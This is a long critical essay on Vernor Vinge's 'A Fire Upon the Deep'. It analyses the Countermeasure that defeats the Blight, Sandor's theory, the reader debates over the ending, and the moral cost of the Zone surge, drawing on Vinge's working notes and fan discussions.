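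In chapter 8, Blueshell tells Ravna that he and Greenstalk learned of an escape plan from a Skroderider on Straum who was a secret message drop for a news service. Some of the researchers suspected a runaway and meant to leave in two ships. They would meet accomplices at the Bottom of the Beyond or, if that failed, signal Relay. Blueshell understood that at least one ship would be carrying the last elements of the Blight's own recipe, removed before the Blight could use them. He therefore describes the cargo as a missing part of the Blight rather than a weapon against it. The Blight thinks that what it lost was probably poison but might have made it stronger.

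The traders came to Relay from Straumli Realm and got the Vrinimi Organization to listen for the refugees. In chapter 33, Pham tells Ravna that this "smells of setup". He thinks the two traders were probably innocent and that something opposed to the Blight may have arranged it. The copies of Arne and Sjana are obvious suspects because they had planned to get a message out, though the humans had planned to do so too.

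### Sandor's theory

Eight days after the destruction of Sjandra Kei, Sandor Arbitration Intelligence posts the message that Ravna's ship receives as *The Blight's goal at the Bottom*. Vinge's notes place the message in chapter 32. It begins with a warning about the Blight's stability, followed by what Sandor's analysts call speculation about the Blight's past.

According to the analysts, the Blight has been searching for something almost from the beginning, far outside the territory it is conquering. It attacked the network and the archives at the Top as part of this search, and it has also sent very large fleets after archives that are not on the Net. Sandor estimates that the search stopped about two thousand seconds before the *Out of Band II* escapes from the port of Harmonious Repose. Less than six hours later, the fleet that will chase the ship begins to gather. The analysts conclude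 that the Blight discovered the ship at the port, and that the ship contains, or is heading for, whatever the Blight has been looking for.

They next ask why the Blight doesn't already hold the Top of the Beyond if it can do so forever. The simplest answer is that it has appeared before and has a natural enemy. They take the rest of the scenario from network security. The defenders in that earlier war destroyed every copy of the Blight's recipe they knew of, but they could never be sure of finding them all on a wide network, so they also sent out enormous numbers of copies of the defence. When a copy reached an archive that held a dormant Blight, nothing happened, because there was no active Blight to fight. Much later, the Straumers found one of these archives and started both the Blight and the defence.

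Vinge seems to have relied on this message to explain the plot. In a note to chapter 41, he asks himself whether he ever says why the Countermeasure was in the lost archive, and answers that he thinks Sandor mentions it. The note suggests he wanted readers to take the theory seriously, but some parts of it have much better support than others.

There was certainly an earlier Blight. In the prologue, the Blight remembers both its old dominion and being "reduced to nothing", and in chapter 41 Pham confirms that the Countermeasure killed it. There is also good evidence that copies of the recipe were hidden. In chapter 29, Pham realizes that the Blight lives in pieces across enormous stretches of time, hiding in archives until conditions suit it. A defence would need to be in the archives too if it had to wait as long as the Blight could.

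The claim that the defenders distributed the Countermeasure everywhere is weaker, because readers see only one archive. The Blight does look for more copies of the poison at the Lab, but those may have been local backups. Vinge was undecided too. In a June 1991 note, he supposes that the Blight later realized, offstage, that it had been "gulled", then considers whether it was just hunting for other "Countermeasure kernels". Hal Finney, a reader, draws a hopeful consequence from Sandor's version in his mailing-list post *A Fire Upon the Deep ending* (1997). Even if the Blight had destroyed this copy, somebody in the Low Beyond might have stumbled on another and worked out how to use it.

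Sandor also says that the defence lay inert until the Blight ran, and perhaps started a little after it. It almost certainly did lie inert, because nothing in the archive could run until someone built it. The order of events is less certain. If the blind spots were there from the beginning, the Countermeasure, or some trick of its makers, was working before the Blight could look for it. The researchers may have started it by accident, just as they started the Blight, and nothing in the prologue shows that the Blight's waking triggered it.

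When Ravna sees the Countermeasure, she recognizes a kind of machine made in the Transcend for use at the Bottom, so the analysts are wrong to take the defence's retreat there as a discouraging sign of weakness. They are right that it needs outside help, since it cannot work properly until Pham's godshatter guides it.

Sandor also proposes a test. If the Blight destroys the ship's destination at once, something there was dangerous to it. If it doesn't, it may have been looking for something to make itself more dangerous. The fleet never arrives, so nobody can run the test as described, but Pham reports in chapter 41 that the Blight now wants to destroy the solar system because it knows what he can do.

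Sandor guesses that the Blight's first defeat marks the beginning of recorded time, and Finney checks this against a figure in the novel. The Zones are shrinking towards the galactic core at 710 metres per second, or about two thousand light-years per billion years. If the defence once pushed the Slow Zone out past the Transcend, the zone would have needed five billion years to shrink the roughly ten thousand light-years to its present size. Finney thought this far too long for the novel's recorded history. Another reader, Damien Sullivan, posting as The Low Golden Willow (1997), replied in *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending* that traces of the past do go back that far and that Finney's first result was right. The prologue also gives five billion years. The match is encouraging, but it depends on a rough distance and on the Zones having always shrunk at the same speed.

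### Whether the Countermeasure is a mind

Vinge gives strong evidence that the Countermeasure is not a superintelligence. If it were, the climax of the novel would be a contest between two of them. When Ravna first sees it in chapter 41, she thinks that "there would be nothing sentient about it", only a machine making the best use of local nature to do what its builder wanted. She is relying on what she has read about such devices and does not know who built this one. Pham is a better witness because his mind is joined to it. As the surge closes over them, he feels it dissolve, "its task done without ever a conscious thought".

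This rules out consciousness but not great intelligence. Vinge separates the two in the prologue, where the narrator remarks that self-awareness is overrated and that even automation with human abilities does not need it. A superintelligence with no inner life could still out-plan everyone in the galaxy, so what the Countermeasure can do matters more than whether it is conscious.

The Countermeasure works badly on its own. Pham explains that all the recent turbulence in the Zones was the Countermeasure "trying to act, but without coordination", and in his notes Vinge calls it "spastic" when nobody is controlling it. Its need for the dying Pham to aim it suggests that it is not a superintelligence.

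The Zones might explain this, since no superhuman mind can work at the Bottom. But once Pham takes control, the Countermeasure temporarily changes the space around Tines' World until it resembles the High Beyond, and perhaps the Low Transcend. If it were a Power waiting for better conditions, it could wake up then. Instead, Pham says that he is still focusing the Countermeasure and that something very far away has heard him.

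There may be minds inside the Countermeasure, however. Pham cites "the ghosts in Countermeasure", Arne and Sjana, on how high the surge could rise, and Ravna doesn't know why he is naming two dead researchers. The copies from the High Lab had evidently escaped with it. The blogger at matt.sh infers that the Countermeasure can run minds of human ability without being a greater mind itself. That is reasonable, but Pham speaks of what Arne and Sjana "thought", in the past tense, so he might be reading a record they left. Vinge complained in a note that the line gave the Olsndots more insight than they had shown before, and told himself to work on the connection with the prologue.

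Vinge's notes about the device are not entirely consistent. At one stage he called it the "Testament", which suggests instructions left by the dead for the living. Elsewhere he wants to make it very explicit that Pham is using it to call for help, then notices that this does not quite fit with its ability to cause a small surge by itself. In one note to chapter 41 he describes a "Something", probably whatever answers the call, as "not directly sentient". In the next he records the "notion that the Zones must be sentient", which would still place the mind outside the device.

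The Countermeasure shifts the Zones so that neither the Blight nor any other advanced computer in the same space can run. Sandor's scenario makes it sound like an antivirus program, which would remove the intruder and leave everything else running. It is even less like a vaccine, which has to work before the infection takes hold. Having the Countermeasure in the same archive as the Blight made nobody at the High Lab safer. The hopeful copy's word, "antidote", suits it better, since people take antidotes after they have been poisoned.

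Unlike a dead man's switch, which goes off when its owner can no longer act, the Countermeasure needs somebody to reach it and operate it. If the *Out of Band II* had been lost on the way, the Countermeasure would probably have gone on disturbing the Zones without hurting the Blight. A guardian mind would not need an operator. It could watch for the Blight, consider the harm that stopping it would do, and decide whether to act. In the novel, Pham and the godshatter make that decision at Tines' World, and whatever hears the call may make a decision of its own.

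The prologue also allows a darker reading. The blogger at matt.sh takes the copies' remark about finding "two" to mean two evils, and asks whether the Countermeasure might be the real evil and the Blight an attempt to stop anyone from using it again. The blogger admits that this fits badly with the Riders' Myth. It also fits badly with the Blight's own thoughts in the prologue, which are about regaining its dominion, not protecting anyone.

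### The Riders' Myth and the makers

The Skroderiders seem to remember something of an earlier Blight, although Finney found no hint in the novel that anyone does. When Pham opens his eyes inside the Countermeasure, he tells Ravna that the Riders' Myth is real and that the Riders "learned the last time". He says there are "Things that don't like the Blight", which Old One had only guessed at. A little later he says the Countermeasure itself is the Rider Myth.

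The Riders have at least existed long enough to know. In chapter 8, few civilizations last longer than a million years, but some Riders still match skrodes of a design more than a billion years old. The Low Golden Willow recalled an age of five billion years, which would take them back to the Blight's first defeat. One would not expect them to keep such a story, though, because the Blight made the skrodes. A myth that old would be poor evidence by itself, and it counts for more here only because Pham endorses it while connected to the device.

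Pham is certain that the Countermeasure "was designed by something beyond the Powers", but he can only guess who made it. He suggests that it may be signalling Cloud People, or that it may work like an insect bite and provoke a much larger reaction. Readers disagreed early on about how much to make of this. Sullivan, quoted in Crosby's *RE: Zones of Thought* (1996), saw the Countermeasure as a flexible piece of nanotechnology, the kind of tool one might expect from the High Transcend. Crosby disagreed, citing Pham's speech. They could both be right, since something beyond the Powers could still have made a tool of this kind.

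Even Pham's certainty calls for some caution, because he has only the remains of one Power to judge by. Old One might have been no better able to tell an older, cleverer Power from something beyond the Powers than Ravna would be to rank the Powers themselves. Vinge apparently did mean something higher. Replying in the 1997 thread, Feynman (1997) reports that Vinge had told him a few years before that the Zones were artificial and that their creator was to the Powers as the Powers are to us. Vinge added, by Feynman's account, that nothing in the book depends on this. The account is second-hand and concerns the Zones, not the Countermeasure.

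The Countermeasure shows that somebody can move the Zones, but not that somebody made them, so the blogger at matt.sh goes too far in treating the Zones as "proven to be artificial" within the story. The Low Golden Willow preferred to think that the whole system was an artefact, built partly to deal with the Blight and partly to protect young civilizations. He admitted that the evidence would fit equally well if somebody had found the Zones already there and expanded them, but he liked his own version because it was "more space operatic".

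Finney (1997), replying to Feynman in the same thread, doubted that anyone would design a galaxy this way. He thought the Cloud People were intelligent clouds of gas in the galactic core, which the Zones might protect from everyone else. But he saw no reason for anyone to believe in them, since a probe could hardly enter the core and return. He also could not see how a cloud would think where every other kind of mind fails. If the purpose was to keep the Powers away from lesser races, the Slow Zone seemed excessive to him, and he would have extended the Beyond to the core.

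Sullivan (1997) replied that an artificial mechanism could distinguish a gas cloud from a human brain and suppress only one of them. He also defended the Slow Zone as the place where new species evolve, arguing that the Beyond is already so overrun that a new race would have no more chance of arising there than new life would have on Earth today. On this view, the makers gave up a great deal of useful space so that strangers could develop in peace, which is stronger evidence of benevolence than anything Old One did. If the makers were mainly protecting the Cloud People, though, humanity's safety may have been an accident.

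## How the Countermeasure is triggered and what it does

Readers see the Countermeasure work only once, in chapter 41. Pham explains what it is doing while he operates it, but he is half in a trance and sometimes in pain, and he answers Ravna's questions out of order while she watches a countdown on her wrist. Put in order, his remarks describe a machine that needs the light of a star and a human to steer it, and even then only starts the job.

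### The storms on the voyage

The process begins weeks before anyone touches the device. According to chapter 33, storms affect about a billionth of the Slow Zone's surface at any time, and an ordinary storm shifts the surface by a light-year over a decade or so. Perhaps once in a hundred thousand years, somewhere in the galaxy, a much worse storm sends out surges that travel faster than light. The fastest of these moved at a light-year per second but travelled less than three light-years. The largest rose thirty light-years and moved at barely a light-year per day.

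The surge that swallows the *Out of Band II* in the same chapter rises at least two hundred. Blueshell works out its shape from when three ships lost contact with one another. He concludes that it was a cliff sweeping in from the side, so it should have a trailing edge and the ship should come out again. He first expects this to take a few hours, but a hundred hours later he and Pham are testing the ramscoop, a slower-than-light drive that collects fuel from the thin gas between the stars.

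The Countermeasure acted without coordination, so the surge was a misfire and went in the wrong direction to do lasting good. The crew had already noted in chapter 33 that the changes most likely to last are radial, toward or away from the galactic core.

### Pham and the sun

When Ravna reaches the Olsndots' freighter, the Blight's fleet is less than forty-five hours away. Pham sits cross-legged in the cargo hold, inside a mass of moving light that has grown out of the walls. The mass looks like a cross-section of something with too many dimensions. Half his hair has burned away, and part of the mass is deep in his chest, though he isn't bleeding. He is in one of his godshatter trances, and a pack named Peregrine is guarding him.

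Vinge skips the moment when Pham and the Countermeasure join, so readers have to work out why it needed him. The godshatter can presumably supply the aim that the Countermeasure lacks, but at the Bottom it has only Pham's brain to run on. In chapter 33, a few hours of trance might give him "an instant of Power-grade thought". Moving the boundary also helps, because the godshatter can do more in a better Zone and so steer better. Pham says that they have "bootstrapped to a decent Zone". In computing, bootstrapping means using a small program to load a larger one. According to a working note to chapter 33, the device was not waiting for Old One in particular. Another Power's godshatter might have done as well.

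The power for this comes from "local energy sources", including the sun. Scrupilo, Woodcarver's chief gunner, has stopped on the hillside to read about spaceships when the afternoon turns cool and the birds begin their evening calls. He realizes he has been looking straight at the sun for five seconds without pain, and he can see sunspots. Then the blue fades from the sky until the stars are the brightest light on the hill. When Peregrine reports that the sun has gone out, Pham tells him this is temporary and that something has to power the manoeuvre.

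Vinge reminded himself in a note to imply that the device takes the energy from above the sun's surface. This would explain why daylight returns as soon as the device finishes, since the star underneath has kept shining. In a draft, he also let the Tines form strange "superpacks" while the sun was dim. He cut them, partly because one of his readers pointed out that they would need technical support, such as high-capacity communication links. In the published version, Pham is the only person on the planet whose thinking seems to improve because of its brief promotion.

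### Why the enemy speeds up

Pham calls the first movement the "reverse surge". The Bottom of the Beyond draws back toward the core, leaving Tines' World in what Pham judges to be at least the High Beyond. Ravna learns of this when her display shows the fleet suddenly moving at twenty light-years per hour.

A ship on ultradrive, the novel's faster-than-light engine, makes many small jumps per second, and its computers must calculate each one first. Before the first surge hit, a Sjandra Kei warship at the Bottom made five jumps per second and covered slightly more than a light-year per hour. Both the computing and the jumps improve with height, so Ravna's speed reading also indicates how far Pham has changed the local physics.

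| Moment in chapter 41 | Fleet's speed | Distance | Time to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravna finds Pham | about 0.9 light-years per hour | about 40 light-years | 45 hours |
| The reverse surge begins | 20 light-years per hour | about 40 light-years | 2 hours |
| Shortly afterwards | 30 light-years per hour | a little under 40 light-years | about 80 minutes |
| Just before the great surge | about 360 light-years per hour | 30 light-years | 5 minutes |
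| Trapped in the Slow Zone | 0.03 of the speed of light | 30 light-years | 1,000 years |

Vinge gives some of these figures, and the rest follow from them. Two hours at twenty light-years per hour puts the fleet forty light-years away. To cover that distance in forty-five hours, it must travel at about 0.9 light-years per hour, which is about right for the Bottom. Thirty light-years in five minutes is 360 light-years per hour, more than seven times the speed at which the *Out of Band II* fled Relay, so Pham's estimate of the new Zone is plausible. The change he calls "local" must also reach at least thirty light-years from the planet for the fleet to benefit from it.

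Ravna asks why Pham would help the Blight, even if it were sure to win. Pham cannot lift Tines' World into a better Zone without also lifting the nearby space that the fleet is crossing, so the fleet speeds up as a side effect. He can accept this only because the *Out of Band II* arrived so far ahead. If the ship had landed with a ten-hour lead, the fleet would have been nine light-years away, a ninety-second trip at its final speed.

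Pham compares the retreating boundary to the sea drawing back before a tsunami. Vinge looked for a word for that retreat, and two people who commented on his drafts suggested "undertow" and "riptide", but neither word means that. The comparison conveys dread but could mislead about the cause, because the sea draws back when a wave is already on its way, while in the novel Pham causes the wave by pulling the boundary back.

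### Why the Blight understands too late

Before the fleet speeds up, Pham tells Ravna that the Blight knows he can destroy it. Some minutes later he laughs and says "the Blight knows, too", as if the Blight has only just found out. The two remarks are consistent if the Blight knew that the cargo was deadly but did not know how it worked. The Blight certainly remembers its first defeat poorly, since in the prologue it isn't even sure that it ever had enemies.

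The Blight also had little reason to suspect a weapon of this kind at the Bottom. Vinge considered adding a line to chapter 41 saying that the Blight never expected the Countermeasure to go there. Its fleet is thrown together from whatever was nearest. In *The Blight's goal at the Bottom*, the Sandor analysts predict that the fleet's equipment will perform worse the deeper it goes, and the reverse surge suddenly removes this handicap. The first sign of the attack would have been a great improvement in the Blight's own ships. By the time the Blight understands, it can only race for the planet, and it falls five minutes short of reaching it.

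### The answer

As the fleet closes in, Pham tells Ravna that something very far away has heard him, and that it is coming. When she asks what is coming, he says, "The Surge." This would fit either of his earlier guesses, the signal or the insect bite.

The blogger at matt.sh also suggests a slingshot. The Countermeasure drags the upper Zones down to itself like a stretched rubber band, then lets go, and the band snaps back past where it started. This explains the order of events, but it doesn't easily explain the energy. A rubber band releases no more energy than someone put into it, and Pham has put in a few minutes of sunlight. Vinge wrote in his notes that the scene should show how great this power is and also "how small it is beside the unseen". That note and Pham's statement that something heard him both suggest that most of the force comes from somewhere else.

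The surge has to be fast. If it moves at a light-year per second, like the fastest on record, it meets the oncoming fleet about twenty-seven seconds after passing Tines' World, while the ships are still some twenty-seven light-years away. If it moved only as fast as the fleet, they would meet halfway, leaving the ships half that distance to go.

Once the Slow Zone covers the fleet, the ultradrive stops working and the ships are left with whatever ordinary speed they had, which may be very little because ultradrive jumps do not change it. The *Out of Band II* reached Tines' World in chapter 37 at only seventy kilometres per second relative to the planet. At that speed, thirty light-years would take about 130,000 years. Pham expects the fleet to arrive in a thousand, so he must assume that its rockets can go much faster. In a note, Vinge calculated the required speed as 0.03 of the speed of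 light, or 9,000 kilometres per second. He warns readers of the annotated edition that he did not recheck his arithmetic, but this calculation is correct.

Ramscoops like the Qeng Ho's could make the same trip in about a century, but an earlier battle destroyed all the fleet's ships that had them. The fleet may still arrive in less than a thousand years, because in the 2011 sequel, *The Children of the Sky*, it gets occasional bursts of speed that should be physically impossible, according to matt.sh.

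Trapping the fleet saves Tines' World, but it doesn't kill the Blight, whose centre is far above in the Transcend. The surge must rise much higher to do that, and Pham isn't sure how high it will go; he says a thousand light-years, then ten thousand. He tells Ravna that Arne and Sjana thought it might break into the Transcend and "encyst the Blight right where it sits", enclosing it as a body walls off a parasite. A surge that stopped short of the Transcend would strand the fleet but leave the Blight ruling whatever remained of the High Beyond.

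Pham adds that this must be what happened before, but he is inferring it, not remembering it. The narrator, a better witness, counts Arne, Sjana, the Straumers and Old One as avenged when the wave arrives, and calls the Countermeasure complete.

### How Pham and the device die

When the boundary has drawn back as far as it will go, the Countermeasure abruptly contracts, and Pham moans. Its light begins to flicker, and he gasps each time it goes dark. Ravna tries to reach him, but razor-sharp edges rake her arms. Then the light goes out for good, with a hiss and a bitter smell.

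Pham himself feels no pain. Vinge describes his last minutes as a scene on an enormous beach, with planets and stars for sand, where he stands with Old One while a wall of water higher than any mountain builds on the horizon. The wave first takes his wider awareness, leaving him only human sight and hearing, and then takes those too.

Pham and the Countermeasure die together because they have become one body, and part of that body cannot survive in the Slow Zone. In a note, Vinge calls Pham's death a "side-effect of Countermeasure's ceasing". The Countermeasure's remains look like rotted wood, with no clear line between them and Pham, whom it impaled. Ravna's display shows no working ultradrive anywhere.

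In an earlier version, the children hurried Pham into a coldsleep box, whose diagnostics showed no pattern left to save. Vinge wanted to "suppress this hope" of reviving Pham. He thought many readers were tired of stories in which death hardly matters because somebody can always revive the dead.

### Whether the ending comes from nowhere

Many readers find this victory contrived. Kara.Reviews' *Review of A Fire Upon the Deep* calls the resolution rather quick and "almost a deus ex machina". BookWyrm's *Review of 'A Fire Upon The Deep' on 'Goodreads'* calls the device that destroys the villain "completely hand-wavy". finminer, a reader at Worlds Without End, wrote in 2019 that the ending is a little deus ex machina but didn't mind, finding that it suits the story.

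The blogger at matt.sh complains more specifically about the pace. The characters spend almost the whole book guessing what the Countermeasure does, then get the answer in about two sentences, which gives the reader "understanding whiplash". The book also doesn't show Pham learning how to use it, which adds to the problem.

Vinge had much the same worry. In a note at the end of chapter 41 he asks, "is the ending still too unexplained?" He thought a direct explanation would make the ending seem less improvised. He could have given one by telling the scene from Pham's point of view, or even from the godshatter's, but he considered it a weakness to write from inside a godlike mind. A consultant with the initials jrf advised him to stay with Ravna throughout. He compromised by keeping Ravna's point of view for the action and moving into Pham's only for the last moments, where the reader learns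 more about Pham than about the machine.

Vinge did plant clues. In chapter 33, while the crew are stuck in the first surge, Pham mentions the Ur-Partition, a mysterious event of five billion years ago. He says some people think it was a "super supersurge" so large that it swallowed every race that might have recorded it. This describes the ending almost exactly, eight chapters early, and Vinge worried in a note that part of the conversation was "a little too apt". Pham nearly repeats it in chapter 41, when he calls the coming surge the one nobody believes in because it left no one to record it. Chapter 33 also establishes that radial surges last, and Sandor has already said in a message that the ancient defence cannot return without outside help.

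The ocean imagery also foreshadows the ending. Ravna thinks of the Beyond as an ocean from chapter 8 on, and by chapter 33 the crew are arguing over whether a Zone storm resembles a storm at sea. Another reader at Worlds Without End, who rarely enjoys the endings of space operas, liked this one and found the ocean and wave motif striking.

Readers may miss the clues because the characters present them as guesses. The blogger at matt.sh observes that when Vinge's characters guess aloud at what is happening, they are usually right, but their true guesses are mixed with false ones. Vinge also withheld the clue that would have connected the others. In April 1991 he decided that the Net's commentators should be right about most of the facts about the Countermeasure, except its connection with the Zone storms. He hoped the cause of the first surge would surprise most readers.

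This seems fair, and it partly answers the complaint. Someone rereading the book can see the surge coming. Amy Harlib, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, enjoyed the surprises and found "bittersweet satisfaction" in how the plot came out. But the surge also depends on somebody or something answering Pham's call, and the book prepares readers for that much less. Apart from the Riders' Myth, which one of Vinge's consultants wanted him to clarify, almost nothing before chapter 41 suggests that anyone lives above the Powers. Vinge knew how this might look. In June 1991 he worried that readers would expect him to resurrect Pham next, and he imagined them grumbling that the author had "already pulled one Power beyond the Powers rabbit out of the hat".

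## What the surge cost and whether it was justified

Pham dies before he can see how far the surge rises, and nobody on Tines' World can go and look. Readers learn about the harm it did only from a few remarks in chapter 41, Ravna's thoughts one evening in the epilogue, and a stranger's message that ends the book.

### How far the Slowness spread

In the epilogue, a couple of months after the surge, Ravna uses the ship's Zone probes to estimate that Tines' World now lies between one thousand and thirty thousand light-years deep in the new Slowness. This is little better than Pham's guess of one to ten thousand. The probes take measurements only at the ship's location, so she can't tell from them what shape the new Slowness has or whether it reaches the Blight.

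In the closing message, the Society for Rational Investigation has lost contact with part of the Net and is sending out pings, short messages that test which sites reply. After 412,000 seconds, a little under five days, it has heard from no site to spinward, the direction in which the galaxy turns. Sites in the other direction reply normally, and somebody is trying to relay messages the long way round the galaxy to learn how big the gap is.

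The surge therefore engulfed one region of the Beyond and left the rest working. SuperSummary's description of a silent sky without the Known Net reflects only the view from Tines' World.

The Society has also tried sending "over the top", through known sites in the Transcend above the gap. None of them answers, and the Society concludes that the catastrophe has engulfed part of the Transcend too. This is the best evidence in the novel that the surge climbed as high as the Blight, but the silence could have other causes. The Society admits that Powers seldom reply to anyone, and the Blight had been killing Powers and wrecking the network at the Top for months.

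Ravna never receives the message. According to SuperSummary, she chooses to believe that the surge destroyed the Blight, but her thoughts in the epilogue are less settled. She reasons that the surge must have destroyed it if the sacrifice had any point, then thinks "If, if, if" and accepts that she will never know.

### The numbers

As the Countermeasure's light begins to fail in chapter 41, Ravna thinks of it as a saviour "that was going to kill a million civilizations". Moments earlier she thought of the trillions above her who lived in peace and were making their own way toward the heights. The scene gives no other figures for the victims, and both of these are her impressions rather than actual counts.

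The figures don't fit together, either. If a million civilizations shared five trillion people, each would have about five million, but Sjandra Kei lost billions and covered only three star systems. Even at one billion people each, a million civilizations would hold a thousand trillion. Ravna has no census of the Beyond, and she is guessing at large numbers while the man she loves dies in front of her.

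Summaries of the novel differ accordingly. SuperSummary says that millions of advanced civilizations lose their technology. Others put the number of civilizations in the thousands, or the deaths in the trillions. The figure of trillions probably comes from Ravna's thought about how many neighbours she had up there, but nothing in the book implies that all of them died.

Vinge gives a still larger figure in the prologue, where he writes that the researchers at the High Lab changed the future of "a thousand million star systems". This figure describes what followed from waking the Blight and isn't a measure of the surge. Many of those systems may also have been uninhabited.

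The toll began before the great surge, with the Countermeasure's misfire in chapter 33. Ravna expects people to be reading about it in the archives a million years later. Anyone caught in it who depended on delicate automation for air or water had to survive until it passed, and Vinge doesn't say what happened to them.

### How a civilization dies in the Slow Zone

The Slowness doesn't make people stupid, and those who die there die because their equipment fails. Ravna had imagined the Slow Zone as a stifling darkness, lit at best by torches and inhabited by cretins. When the first surge catches the *Out of Band II*, she is surprised at how little has changed. The walls still glow, and everyone aboard can still think.

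A fire in chapter 33 shows how this could happen, although the ship is still in the Beyond at the time, just low enough that its automation is unreliable. Half an hour after Pham starts installing new control software, the crew hear banging, which turns out to be tonnes of their water escaping into space. The diagnostic displays still show green because the status program is repeating old reports. Outside the workshop, the automatic guns that Pham set up against Blueshell have been firing continuously and have melted. The workshop is burning, the fire-suppression system is dead, and the ventilation keeps feeding the flames.

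Pham calls these "interlocking failures". Each safety system depends on another that has already failed, and the system that should warn the crew has failed too. Blueshell finds a workaround by hand and Pham gets the vents closed, but the ship has lost half its water. In a working note, Vinge wondered how many readers in 1992 would believe such apparently unconnected failures, and predicted that after about 1996 they might be a news cliché.

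The crew had a ship meant for low regions, two experienced spacers who knew its systems, and time to repair the damage. An orbital city near the Top would have none of these. Its inhabitants may never have run the air supply themselves, and the machines that ran it for them would all fail at about the same time. They couldn't make replacements, because the nearly sentient factories would have stopped too.

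A civilization's height in the Beyond probably made a great difference to whether its people survived. Sjandra Kei's finest warship, the *Ølvira*, needs only three crew because its processors do most of the work. At the Bottom it falls behind converted freighters, which are clumsy and poorly automated but have dozens of people aboard and keep going. The most advanced societies would have suffered most in the same way, because they relied on the most sophisticated machines and had the fewest people who could manage without them. A farming planet with breathable air could lose every computer and still feed many of its people.

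Machine minds had no such refuge. Ravna thinks that a Power in the Slowness "would likely be a living thing no more", and that the surge may have destroyed some Powers besides the Blight. Nobody in the novel accuses those other Powers of any wrongdoing. The less powerful machine minds of the Beyond would probably have stopped working too, along with people who had merged too closely with their computers.

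### Survivors and what they lost

Some survivors of the surge were only cut off, though for those on a ship between stars this could mean a slow death. Ravna imagines millions of starships stranded this way. A crew needs a ramscoop and working sleep capsules to have much hope of surviving.

The surviving warships of Sjandra Kei have some ramscoops. Their crews had named themselves the Aniara Fleet, after an old story about a ship that leaves a dying civilization and drifts through space until its life support fails. Ravna expects them to find a world instead. Vinge considered giving them a colony, Aniara's Port, in a later book. He noted that centuries later its people might remember Kjet Svensndot, the captain who answered Ravna's call for help, as a villain.

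Isolation can be bearable on a planet. Tines' World's antigravity device will wear out within a few years, but Peregrine, the pack who guarded Pham during his trance, expects the Tines and humans to build spaceships in about a century and slower-than-light starships perhaps a century later. He points out that Nyjora, the ancestral world of the Beyond's humans, regained spaceflight less than two centuries after a dark age, even though it had worse records.

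Other losses cannot be undone by any amount of work. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki about storytelling, describes the Age of Failed Dreams, when people in the Slow Zone learned that faster-than-light travel, immortality and strong artificial intelligence were impossible there. The peoples caught in the surge had all the technology their former Zones allowed, and their descendants will have to learn the same limits.

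They also lost the chance to become Powers. The value of that chance is hard to judge, because a race that tries may end up as some other Power's prey. Vinge was uneasy about Ravna's sympathy for the peoples climbing toward the heights, noting that it might be inconsistent with her view of transcendence.

### Would the Blight have lasted?

The case for the surge starts from the claim that the Blight would have held the Top of the Beyond forever. If the Blight was instead going to lose interest after ten years, as perversions normally do, the peoples of the region would have suffered terribly for a decade but could have recovered. The surge would then have inflicted an indefinite loss to spare them that decade.

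Sandor's analysts feared a "stable necrosis", but they had been watching the Blight for only a year, and an ordinary Power can stay interested in the Beyond for longer. They also saw no change inside the Blight, though it is unclear how they could tell from outside.

The prologue gives readers better evidence, since the Blight returns there after five billion years with exactly the same aims. A mind copied from a stored recipe would naturally keep its old aims, so the long interval doesn't prove that the Blight is stable while running. But it doesn't behave like a Power passing through a phase, and its first reign ended because an enemy destroyed it, not because it lost interest.

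Pham didn't have the information in the prologue, but he was joined to the Countermeasure, which had ended the Blight's first reign. So he had better grounds than Sandor for expecting the Blight to last, though he didn't explain them to Ravna.

### Was anything gentler available?

The Blight had already killed several Powers, so no fleet in the Beyond could have beaten it. A small surge would have stopped only the ships approaching Tines' World. To reach the Blight itself, the surge had to pass through all the inhabited space in between.

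Ravna mentions one other possibility in chapter 33. She tells the commanders from Sjandra Kei that a sixty-hour lead over the pursuers might be enough to get word out about whatever is on Tines' World, even if the enemy fleet survives. If someone had done this, another group might have used a copy of the Countermeasure later, after the peoples of the region had brought their ships into port and prepared to live without thinking machines.

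A public warning over the Net would have saved a great many lives if it had worked, but the Blight read the Net too. It was already hunting for the Countermeasure, and a warning would have told it what the weapon did. Nobody knew where to find another copy. The warning might well have lost the galaxy its one good chance to stop the Blight, so Pham can hardly be blamed for not trying it with the Blight's fleet so close.

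He had less excuse for not knowing how large the surge would be, and he may have had no control over its size. He also began the operation before he fully understood it, since it is already under way when he tells her, "I see now, Countermeasure, what it is." Nothing in the scene suggests that he could have stopped it then.

### How sure he needed to be

Suppose the surge is certain to kill *S* people, and that without it the Blight would kill *B* people with probability *p*. Doing nothing would then lead to *p* × *B* deaths on average, so the surge saves lives on average only if *p* is greater than *S*/*B*.

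Vinge doesn't give the numbers, so the ones here are invented. If the surge kills two trillion people and the Blight would kill ten trillion, Pham needs to be more than 20 percent sure that the Blight would do it. If the surge kills nine trillion, he needs to be more than 90 percent sure. If it kills more people than the Blight could, even certainty about the Blight wouldn't justify it on these terms.

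The formula assumes that the surge works. If the surge has only an even chance of reaching the Blight, and its two trillion victims are people the Blight would have left alone, the expected benefit halves and the threshold doubles from 20 to 40 percent. That is why it matters so much whether the last message is right about the Transcend.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a life lost to the Blight, because the Blight often keeps people alive and uses them. Strange Horizons describes it as destroying thousands of worlds by enslaving every mind on them. Many people would consider that as bad as death or worse, but a slave might one day go free, as Greenstalk did. The Blight took her over at Harmonious Repose through her skrode, which Pham then destroyed. She was like a stroke patient for weeks afterwards, but by the end of the voyage she was comforting Ravna. She was under the Blight's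 control only briefly, and nobody in the book sees a human recover. Still, the people killed by the surge had no chance of being freed.

The Blight and the surge also had different victims. Sandor's warning was about the *High* Beyond. The Blight might have largely ignored the Middle and Low Beyond, which were poorer and harder for it to work in, although it came down far enough to destroy Relay. Some of the worlds the surge engulfed may therefore have had little to fear from the Blight.

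Ravna thinks that in some ways the surge "was a worse thing than the Blight itself". She is right that it was faster and more indiscriminate, since the Blight took a year to conquer what it held and people could sometimes flee. But the children and grandchildren of those who survive in the Slowness will have minds of their own. If the Blight was permanent, that is a strong argument for the surge, because every later generation at the Top would have been the Blight's property.

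### One innocent Skroderider

The epilogue contains a much smaller version of the same problem. Greenstalk wants to settle and raise her young on a tropical atoll. Within a decade, hundreds of Riders may live along the shore, all from a species the Blight can use. Ravna considers the danger vanishingly small because Greenstalk no longer has a true skrode. Woodcarver, who must give permission, is still afraid and sees in Greenstalk "a risk that goes beyond the stars".

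Peregrine knows that a prudent medieval ruler would grant the request, leave Greenstalk on the island, and come back in a day or two to kill her. The formula gives this murder some support. If we weigh a few hundred Riders against a few trillion people, killing the Riders saves lives on average if the chance of disaster is above about one in ten billion. Nobody on Tines' World could be confident that the risk was lower than that.

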